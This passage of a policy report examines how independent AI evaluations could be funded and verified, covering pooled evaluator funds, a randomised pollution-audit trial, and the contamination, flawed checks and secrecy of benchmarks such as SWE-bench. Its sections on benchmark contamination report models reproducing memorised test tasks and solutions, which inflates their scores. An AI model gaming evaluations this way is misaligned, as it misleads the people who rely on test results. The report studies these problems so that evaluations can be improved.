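A pooled fund would remove much of the pressure on testers to keep a developer's business, because the developer would have no contract to withdraw after a harsh report. Some pressure would remain if the developer could influence the fund's administrator.

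Central assignment also stops a developer from picking the most lenient evaluator. Random assignment removes the average bias from that choice, although a developer may still get a strict or lenient evaluator by chance. Averaging two evaluators' judgements would reduce this effect of chance by about 30%. A random draw is safer than a fixed rotation, because a developer that knew the order could time a release to get the evaluator it preferred.

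### Three proposals

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Leading AI companies would then provide most of the funding, and charities could contribute. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would need red-teaming experience and strong internal security, and would have to stop evaluating a company after a set period.

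In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a larger role for the federal government. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms and assign them to audits, and developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so they want Congress to give the government a firm role in overseeing private auditors.

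Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fund would have five budget accounts, one each for ordinary evaluations, the reserve, shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. The account for shared methods could pay for test software and training materials that everyone may use on equal terms, so it would help with the free-rider problem as well as conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues do not say what share each account should receive.

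| | AI Assessment Fund | Federal clearinghouse | Compulsory fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers pay? | No | Only if they opt in | Yes, by law |
| Basis of the fee | Capital spending on general-purpose AI | An industry fee | Expected testing work, on a sliding scale |
| Who runs it? | An independent nonprofit | A federal clearinghouse | A separately governed administrator within the body that approves evaluators |
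| Who chooses the evaluator? | The fund | The clearinghouse | The administrator, with an independent committee |

### What a levy on capital spending would raise

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending is money for lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The calculation is

contribution = 0.0005 × capital spending

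Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion each. They round the resulting contributions to between $10 million and $50 million and compare them to the average audit fees of large American companies. The table also shows the rate applied to the combined spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, using figures from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

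| Capital spending | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|
| One company, $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| One company, $100 billion | $50 million |
| Four largest US spenders in 2025, $410 billion | $205 million |
| The same four, planned for 2026, $725 billion | about $363 million |

Even the smallest of these contributions is close to CAISI's entire 2026 budget, and $363 million is about four times AISI's ordinary annual budget. The $363 million is an upper bound for the four companies, because the levy covers only spending on general-purpose AI. The $725 billion also includes other spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses and on data centres that cloud customers use for unrelated work.

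Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so the data centres they use appear in other companies' accounts. The levy could charge Microsoft or Amazon for a data centre and charge the developer that trains its models there almost nothing. Counting rented computing would fix this, but the fund would then have to avoid charging both the owner and the renter for the same machines.

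The fund's income would also rise and fall with investment. At a constant rate, the four companies' contributions would grow by 77% between 2025 and 2026. A slump in data centre construction could cut them just as sharply while existing models still needed testing. A fee based on expected testing work would be steadier, although developers would have a reason to argue that their models were simple to test.

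### A randomised trial of pollution audits

For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The rules already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and required audit teams to renew their certification every two years. Dishonest auditors could lose their certification.

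These safeguards did not work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit. Some auditors were evidently inventing readings. Rotation and licensing, which several AI proposals recommend, were not enough while factories chose and paid their auditors.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 233 plants chosen at random went into a new system, and the other 240 stayed in the old one. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced "back-checks" after a random 20% of the auditors' visits, measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

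In the second year, the researchers linked auditors' pay to their accuracy, measured by the gap between their readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay therefore remained 45,000 rupees per audit.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while back-checks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system made these false readings about 80% less likely. Some auditors still understated pollution. Under the new system, 39% of their particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

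Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in wastewater. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Part of the estimated effect was due to a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

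### What the trial can and cannot tell an AI fund

The trial tested all these measures together, so it cannot show how much central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depended on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Back-checks alone would be weak, because auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. If the fee were too low to cover the measurements, auditors would again be tempted to invent them.

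The pollution that auditors reported at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the comparison between the two years was not randomised. Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators for following an approved plan, without a bonus for accuracy, so their proposal differs from the package that worked in Gujarat.

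The trial did not test a levy either. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the plants in the new system did not have to pay for their audits. The results therefore don't show whether companies would pay into a fund willingly or try to avoid paying.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same economists, describes a separate experiment that raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Officials cited the plants for more violations, but in preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The economists thought this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. More AI testing could have a similarly weak effect if nothing happens to a developer after a bad result.

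The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old audit system a "straw-man" because independent auditors would unsurprisingly do better than ones the factories had chosen and paid. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The criticism is a fair warning against expecting as large an effect in AI evaluation. There is no public evidence that AI evaluators sell invented results for less than the cost of a test, so a fund would have less outright dishonesty to remove.

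Occasional rechecks would also deter AI evaluators less, because they carry out fewer tests. An audit team in Gujarat could make up to 45 visits a year. If it always lied, a 20% chance of a back-check after each visit made it almost certain to face one. An AI evaluator that tested three models a year would face at least one recheck with probability

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

An AI fund would therefore have to repeat a larger share of tests. It would also need developers to preserve the exact model version and settings. Otherwise, a second evaluator might get a different result simply because the model had changed.

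Even though it had the evidence, Gujarat's regulator took until January 2015 to introduce the random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks it had approved in 2012, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study.

### How other fields collect the money

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several methods of charging an industry for independent scrutiny, taken from company auditing, medicine and finance. None of these methods does everything a pooled fund for AI testing would have to do.

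The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of public companies and is itself overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and later amendments, public companies and securities brokers must pay fees to support the PCAOB or face legal action. But the fees fund only this supervision, and each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB is therefore a better model for collecting money than for assigning evaluators.

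Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines since 1992. A company cannot take its application to a more lenient reviewer, because the agency makes the decision itself. This separates paying for a review from choosing the reviewer more fully than the PCAOB's system does. But the agency reviews the results of the company's own clinical trials, while an AI fund would also pay for new tests.

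Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm always pays. When the authority appoints the reviewer, this is a practical way to pay for an extra investigation after an AI incident. When the firm does, it has the usual conflict of interest of choosing and paying its own reviewer, although the regulator has at least forced the review to take place.

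An irrevocable trust funds Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust started with $130 million to cover six years, or nearly $22 million a year. Meta cannot take the money back, and it does not hold the board members' contracts. A separate group of trustees must agree before anyone can end a member's contract early. These rules protect individual members well, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

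An AI fund could combine the PCAOB's power to collect fees with the drug regulator's control over who does the review. A trust could add protection by holding several years' funding in advance.

### Could a developer leave after a bad report?

In a voluntary fund, a developer cannot dismiss its evaluator, but it can stop contributing. If five developers each pay a fifth of the budget, one departure forces the fund to cut its work by 20% or raise the others' fees by 25%. The fund's managers might therefore avoid assigning strict evaluators to a developer that threatens to leave. Developers that expect poor results may never join.

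Supporters of opt-in schemes believe developers will gain enough to join. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, argues that companies will take part to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. A developer would presumably weigh those benefits against the fee and the likely damage from a critical report. Stronger legal protection would persuade more developers to join, but it could reduce their liability for harm that evaluators failed to foresee.

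Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that a market of licensed evaluators would work even if developers joined. He expects evaluators to compete on speed and cost at the expense of safety, with little fear of punishment. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for example, were fined only $745,000. Having the fund assign evaluators would answer part of this objection, because developers could no longer reward the quickest or cheapest one. But the fund could make the same mistake if it gave too much weight to low bids.

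Collecting several years of fees in advance would give the fund time to replace a developer that left. A compulsory fee would be more secure, because a developer could not avoid it by leaving. A law that requires an audit, as Illinois's SB 315 does, could also require companies to pay for it through a fund. NPR reported that the voluntary document AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 signalled no government regulation for now, so the federal government seems unlikely to create a compulsory fund soon.

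### Who might capture the fund?

A fund with few contributors could come to depend on them, even if none has a vote. Managers would know that a large developer could campaign for lower fees or a weaker law. The risk would be greater in the AI Assessment Fund, where developers pay voluntarily and their industry body helps set up the fund. Koivula and Tlaie chose an independent administrator, which reduces the risk, but they also want industry to have a say in who qualifies as an evaluator.

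Kalkar and colleagues would let developers and evaluators give technical advice on what a test should cover, but not vote on who gets the work. Evaluators need this restriction too because they could otherwise use the fund to award themselves contracts or shut out new competitors. Employees of an evaluation company that could benefit from such a fund helped write the paper, which is another reason to publish the rules for assigning work.

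Public oversight creates a different risk by exposing the fund to the political pressures CAISI already faces. Mixed funding can help if the funders do not judge the work. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Separate committees handle its research and its reviews, and they are independent of these sponsors and of each other.

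### Would a shared fund break competition law?

Competing companies can get into legal trouble if they agree on prices or act together to exclude a supplier, so developers would run that risk if they jointly set evaluators' pay or decided which evaluators could work. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit make these decisions. The AI Safety Fund is a precedent, since an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially ran it.

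The administrator would also have to protect the information it used to calculate fees. A company's spending on AI, or the number of models it expects to release, could help competitors predict its plans. The fund could publish total income and a general fee scale without revealing these details.

A fee set by law would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would not be agreeing on it among themselves. A voluntary fund would need legal advice before it started, and might also register with the competition authorities, as MLCommons does, to limit the damages it could face.

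### Are there enough evaluators?

Random assignment works best when many evaluators can do the job. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the study's first year, and auditors offered to do more work than the new system needed, partly because it paid nearly twice the usual price. In AI, perhaps only a few teams can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. With so few, a developer could guess which team it would get, and conflicts of interest might rule out one or two of them.

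NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a report by a US Commerce Department agency, had already described a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply.

A large levy could raise more money than evaluators could use well at first. AISI employs just over 100 technical staff on an ordinary budget of about $88 million. At the same ratio, $363 million would support more than 400, over eight times METR's total staff. Hiring them all at once would mostly raise salaries. Starting the levy at a lower rate and raising it as more people qualified would make better use of the money. The Federation of American Scientists and Kalkar and colleagues both propose supporting new evaluators, which could gradually widen the choice of evaluators.

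Additional evaluators would still need reliable methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the settings where the tests took place. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to say when no reliable method exists for a question. In its early years, a fund might do more good by paying for better methods and training than by commissioning as many evaluations as it could afford.

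Independent funding also does not guarantee that evaluators will learn what they need. CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Koivula and Tlaie recommend a protected way for evaluators to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so a developer could not pass a test by withholding information.

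## What does open release gain, and what does it use up?

An evaluator can publish the software that runs a test, the test items, the transcripts of what each model did, or just the scores. People may call a test "open" when only one or two of these are public, and publishing each has different benefits and drawbacks.

Software usually improves with use, because users report faults and some write fixes that everyone can download. Published test items, however, lose value once models train on them. Transcripts, which are full records of a model's prompts, answers and tool use, let outsiders see why a model failed. But they also contain the items and often the answers, so publishing them gives away much of the test. Scores reveal the least about the items, but they are hard to check on their own.

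### Open software lowers the cost of entry

Outsiders have added a lot to Inspect, the free testing software that AISI released in May 2024. More than 240 people have contributed to its main program. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own testing software, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built a cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes improvements to it, which other users get for free.

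Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a companion collection of ready-made tests, which has grown from dozens to more than 200 on subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. According to the maintainers' funding appeal, Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on the copy in this collection. American officials therefore reused work that the British government had helped pay for.

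In June 2026 AISI added its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods used in testing. It covers writing repeatable tests, running untrusted code in isolation, auditing calls to model providers, giving researchers machines and data, and hosting the largest downloadable models on a supercomputer. AISI says most teams build all this from scratch. A new evaluator can now copy the design, but AISI has released only part of the code, and a university group would still have to pay for computing and staff.

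### Shared records make results easier to check

Readers may be unable to compare scores even when they are public. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model that scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another. The testers had used different harnesses (the software that runs the test).

Every Eval Ever is the EvalEval Coalition's common format for test results. Each record lists who ran the test, which model and settings they used, and how they calculated the score. It can also include every individual answer. Free programs convert results from Inspect and two other popular harnesses into this format. By May 2026 the coalition's public database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate conservatively that repeating those runs would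 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

They also showed why individual answers are worth publishing. They reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public benchmark collection, and compared each answer with the official records. One test could not be compared because a software change had reordered the data, so the same instructions selected different examples. In another, the official record showed blank answers and a score of zero for a model called Pythia, while the new run produced real answers and a low but positive score. Both differences would have been hard to explain from averages alone.

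A common format cannot restore information that nobody recorded. In 98% of the database's results, the source does not identify the service that ran the model. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers often leave out such details.

### How a test gets into training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text and code from the internet. The software that collects this data may copy a test's web page, or a forum post or research paper that quotes its questions. The answers may also have been online before anyone built the test.

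SWE-bench, a popular test of programming ability, has this last problem. It uses real bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden checks then run the new code. But the original fix is still public, often with release notes that describe it, so a developer could remove every copy of SWE-bench from its training data and still train on the answers.

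Test builders can make accidental copying less likely by putting the items in a password-protected file, which automated copying software cannot read even if the password is public. They can also add a "canary string", a unique run of characters that developers can search for to find the file and remove it from their training data. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the file. But the string works as a filter only if developers search for it, and they will miss copies posted without it.

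Another way to detect contamination is to ask a model for details it could not have worked out. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. One model judged how much each response disclosed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or repairs. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

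OpenAI published examples but no count of how many tasks each model had memorised, so its evidence is stronger on whether models had seen the tasks than on how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 did solve 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which hints at the effect. In one of them, the hidden checks required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it. Some of the 31 successes may have been good guesses, but if all came from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score on the 500 tasks.

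### What the SWE-bench audits found

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be the reliable version of SWE-bench. OpenAI created it with SWE-bench's original developers (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 OpenAI released 500 that had passed.

OpenAI audited that version in February 2026 and recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. It withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit, which it described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

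| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter had flagged |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Flawed tasks | At least 59.4% of the 138 | 249 according to the engineers, 200 according to AI agents and a researcher |
| Estimate for all public tasks | None | About 30% |

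The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full test. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the checks required details that the problem did not, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they tested for features that the problem had not mentioned. One SWE-Bench Pro task specified a single space, but the hidden check required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

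Faulty checks can also make models look better than they are. Some broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had checks so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 to 249 tasks are broken, only 66% to 73% of the test is sound, so at least 8 to 14 points of that 80.3% must have come from broken tasks.

METR found that code can pass automated checks without being good enough to use, a further problem that better checks would only partly solve. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers decided whether they would accept models' changes into their projects. Because maintainers also reject some human repairs, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by the human rate. With a human acceptance rate of 68%, for example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After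 this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score.

### What the audits say about outside scrutiny

Outsiders found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. The day after OpenAI recommended the test, a forum user published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. In many of them, the checks barely covered the requested feature. In one, a model had to give the wrong answer to pass, because the builders had copied a faulty check from the original project. The audit relied heavily on Claude's analysis, which was less thorough than having five engineers review each task. But OpenAI later found the same kinds of fault.

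OpenAI withdrew its recommendation more than four months after that post. A commenter who had audited the whole test said they had reported the faults to its maintainers and received no reply. The ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June for a different reason. According to The Decoder, some models had copied the correct repair from a project's record of past changes. Because the test items were public, several people could find errors independently, but nobody had to act on what they found.

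OpenAI's audits were not fully independent, because its models are evaluated on both tests. It also had a reason to want SWE-Bench Pro replaced. In Artificial Analysis's index, its coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76.

The findings may still be correct despite this conflict of interest. OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model, and anyone can inspect the public tasks. But OpenAI reviewed the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so it was more likely to find checks that were too strict than ones that were too lenient, which could affect its conclusions. An independent auditor would also want to examine tasks that models passed easily.

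That would take a lot of work. OpenAI's two audits required at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews by software engineers, and few university groups could afford that many. Language models make a first search for faults much cheaper, as the forum audit showed, but the engineers found more broken tasks than OpenAI's AI agents did.

### Why some biological and cyber items should stay private

Publishing most coding tests would, at worst, make their scores meaningless, but publishing some biological and cyber test items could help someone cause harm.

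Experts marking a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon need a guide to the correct steps and common mistakes. Even if parts of this information are already public, the guide gathers them in one place and confirms which are right. In cybersecurity, a test item based on an unrepaired flaw could show criminals how to break into real systems. A transcript may be more dangerous than the question, because it can contain a model's complete and successful answer.

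Publishing a test could also teach the dangerous skill to future models. Jay, who leads technical work on Inspect Evals, suggests asking before release whether it would be acceptable for developers to train on the test. This may be acceptable for a test of moral reasoning, since training on it could improve the model's behaviour, but it is clearly unacceptable for a test of weapons knowledge.

Some cyber tests can still be made public. Cybench's puzzles are public, and a test builder can invent a computer network with flaws that exist nowhere else. A test item based on a real flaw also becomes less dangerous once most users have installed the fix. But nobody can issue a fix like that for a disease, so a biological test item that reveals a dangerous method may have to stay private indefinitely.

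Secrecy also makes a test's faults harder to find. Experts checked SWE-bench Verified carefully before its release, and it still contained many faults. A secret biological test could have just as many, and only a few authorised people could find them. The builder could reduce this risk by paying a second group of cleared experts to review the items. It could also publish the scoring method and some harmless sample questions.

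### Who pays for upkeep?

Open tools are free to download, but somebody has to repair them. AISI pays for much of this work on Inspect, with help from users such as METR and from Meridian Labs, a company founded by Inspect's creator. Some contributors have less secure support. Meridian Labs had built on one programmer's code, but in Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, that programmer asked donors for another $10,000 to cover the next month.

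AISI pays the nonprofit Arcadia Impact to maintain Inspect Evals. For September to November 2025, Arcadia asked for funding for three full-time staff. AISI offered about £53,000, enough for 1.2, because of its own budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax. This left the maintainers with less than two thirds of the engineering time they needed to answer most requests promptly. They asked donors on Manifund, a charitable funding site, for $50,000 and received it.

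With that money, the three months cost about £90,000. A full year at the same rate would cost £360,000, or roughly half a per cent of AISI's ordinary annual budget. One of the donors, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that the project deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars from a large funder. The collection has since more than doubled, so its upkeep presumably costs more now.

Every Eval Ever depends mainly on people at universities and companies, including IBM and Hugging Face, who contribute results and code. The project rewards large contributions with co-authorship of its papers. This gives people a reason to add a new set of results, but little reason to spend years correcting old ones. The Founders Pledge grant mentioned earlier was for a dashboard.

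Grants and academic credit tend to favour new benchmarks over upkeep, because a new test produces a paper and a ranking while a repaired one looks much as it did before. Arcadia's maintainers say that people who write a test have too little incentive to check its quality thoroughly. Volunteer effort can also go to new tests rather than upkeep. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes organising groups of volunteers to add tests to Inspect Evals. Each new test gives the paid staff more code to review and maintain.

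Funders sometimes support existing tests. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced grants from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to projects including SWE-bench. But when SWE-bench's maintainers tested the then-current generation of models the following February, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) described the official ranking as still "infrequently updated".

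When nobody repairs the official version of a benchmark, users may fix their own copies. Epoch AI, for example, leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified*, which could change a score by up to 3.2 percentage points, although Epoch expects a much smaller effect. Epoch also upgraded its testing software in February 2026 and by default shows only results from the newer version. These are sensible decisions, but if every evaluator makes different ones, scores reported under the same benchmark name stop being comparable.

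### What if the host changes hands?

Many open tests depend on Hugging Face to store and distribute their files. It hosts the Every Eval Ever database and the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. A change by the host can unintentionally break a test. When Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of its software, some Inspect Evals tests stopped working.

In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia sells the chips many developers use and releases its own models. It would therefore own the main library of tests for both its own models and those of its customers. It could later raise prices or change who may upload files, though there is no evidence that it plans to.

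Anyone can copy public data to another site, which limits the host's power. Moving a whole project is harder, because test software contains links to the old location and contributors use the host's tools to submit and check their work. A project could prepare by keeping a second copy at a university or public archive and occasionally testing that its software runs from there. Copying costs little money, but someone has to be responsible for it.

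### Staged release and scheduled replacement

A test builder can publish some items and keep others back. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. The public tasks come from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Scale AI hoped these licences would deter developers from training on the code. OpenAI still found signs of contamination, though fewer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, so the licences do not fully prevent it.

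A builder can also wait to publish items until they are retired from the test. Suppose a test has 500 private items, and every six months the builder replaces the oldest 100 and publishes them. Each item would then stay in use for two and a half years. Outsiders could eventually check every question and recalculate old scores, but they might find an error only after a buyer or regulator had relied on the result.

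Esposito and Zhang provide a simple way to think about how much replacement a test needs. In their model, a benchmark's validity, meaning how well it distinguishes between current models, changes from one period to the next as follows:

next validity = (1 − δ) × current validity + renewal

Here δ is the share of its validity that the test loses each period. To stay equally useful, the test needs renewal equal to δ times its current validity. If a private test lost 10% a year and an open one lost 30%, the open test would need three times as much renewal. Without renewal, the private test would keep 81% of its validity after two years and the open one 49%. These rates are invented, and the true ones probably differ a lot between subjects.

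New items also make it harder to compare scores over time. If a model scores lower on the new items than on the old ones, the new items may be harder, or the model may have memorised the old ones. The builder can test both sets on an older model whose training ended before either set, or its source material, went online. That model cannot have memorised the answers, so any gap between its two scores estimates how much the sets differ in difficulty.

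Replacing items properly is expensive. OpenAI needed about 5,100 expert reviews to select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or roughly ten for each task it kept. At that rate, replacing 100 items every six months would take about 2,000 reviews a year, and the later audit suggests that even this many would miss some faults. The original grant for a new open test could cover several years of this work and set a date for retiring the test if nobody renews it.

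## Can outsiders verify results from a test they cannot see?

Keeping test items private stops developers from training on them, but it also stops buyers, regulators and other researchers from inspecting them. These outsiders have to trust the test's owner, which may earn money from the companies it ranks. Each check available to them covers only part of what the owner claims.

### Hiding the questions and publishing the design

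In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, answer keys and scoring rules. The design is the ability the test should measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. They recommend hiding the content and publishing the design. The SAT already works roughly this way. The College Board keeps its current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

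The case for hiding a test's content draws on economic models of cheating. The owner of a test chooses a scoring rule, and a developer builds a model that earns a high score at a low cost. If the developer knows the questions, memorising the answers may be the cheapest way to raise the score. If it doesn't, preparing for particular questions is riskier, and improving the model's general ability becomes more attractive. In an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, people who don't know how an examiner will weight several measures spread their effort across all of them. Hiding the weights can work better than the best open scoring rule if those people dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the examiner does.

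Secrecy does not always help in these models. Participants who pool their information can work out parts of a hidden rule, which puts isolated participants at a disadvantage. A hidden rule can also produce less accurate results than a public one if its owner misjudges what participants believe about it.

The models assume that the developer might cheat and that the test's owner wants an accurate score, so they give outsiders no reason to trust the owner. Truong and colleagues base their discussion of trust on case studies of the SAT, NIST's face-recognition test, Scale AI's private leaderboards, Chatbot Arena and HELM. They ran no experiments, and they used their own judgement to rate how far people trust each organisation.

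Their proposal is also unclear about whether scoring rules should be published. It counts the rules as content, which should stay hidden, but also recommends publishing scoring methods. Outsiders need the rules to check a model's score, even if they have a complete record of its answers. A test's owner can usually publish the rules and hide only the questions and answer keys.

Private items can make a test less useful if they differ from its public description. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. They measured the gap between each benchmark's scores and how well the models met customers' needs. Making the items private narrowed this gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. On the simulated clinical test, for example, the hidden items gave more credit for general reasoning and less for medical knowledge than the public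 version did. The developers' models were already strong at reasoning, so their scores rose even though they were no better for medical users.

When the hidden items rewarded the same skills as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. The researchers set the differences by hand, so the simulation cannot show how often real private tests have this problem. But it gives outsiders a reason to ask for evidence that hidden items match the published design.

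### Three claims behind a private score

Anyone who relies on a private test score trusts that the items are sound, that the evaluator ran the test as stated, and that no developer saw the answers. An item is sound if its question is clear, its answer is correct and it tests the intended ability. To run the test as stated, the evaluator must use the named model, items, software and computing budget, and report any attempts that failed for technical reasons. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a secret test can still have many errors in its answer key.

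| Safeguard | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Public samples | The format and apparent difficulty of the items | That the hidden items are as good as the ones the owner chose to show |
| A second private set | Whether a model does worse on items its developer has not seen | That the two sets are equally hard and free of faults |
| Published hashes | That the owner has not changed the items since a certain date | That the items are sound, or that nobody saw them |
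| Independent reruns | Whether another team gets a similar score | That the items are sound and the answers did not leak before both runs |
| Secure computing | That a particular program tested a particular model file | That the items are sound, or that customers get the same model |
| Delayed release | Whether the old items were sound and the scoring was correct | That nobody saw the answers before their release |

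The owner of a test can publish a hash of every item before testing begins. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. With modern methods, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a matching hash. If the owner later shows an item to a reviewer, the reviewer can recalculate the hash and confirm that the item has not changed.

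The owner should add a long random string to each item before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who guessed a short question could confirm the guess by calculating its hash.

Hashes also make sampling fairer, because a reviewer can pick items at random from the published list and the owner cannot replace a bad item with a better one. But the hashes do not prove that the evaluator used those items in the test. To check that, a reviewer would need the records of the run, which the owner could also hash.

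Secure computing relies on processors that can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program. In principle, a developer could load its model into the sealed area and an evaluator could load the questions, without either seeing what the other loaded. The developer would have to agree to this, and outsiders would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Researchers have broken some of these processors' protections.

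Independent reruns are the most familiar check, but they are hard to interpret if the conditions differ. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why Epoch's scores for OpenAI's models differed from OpenAI's own. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, it may have used more compute, or the scores may have differed because OpenAI's covered 180 problems and Epoch's covered 290. A rerun that differs in all three ways cannot show whether the original score was wrong.

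### How many items does an outsider need?

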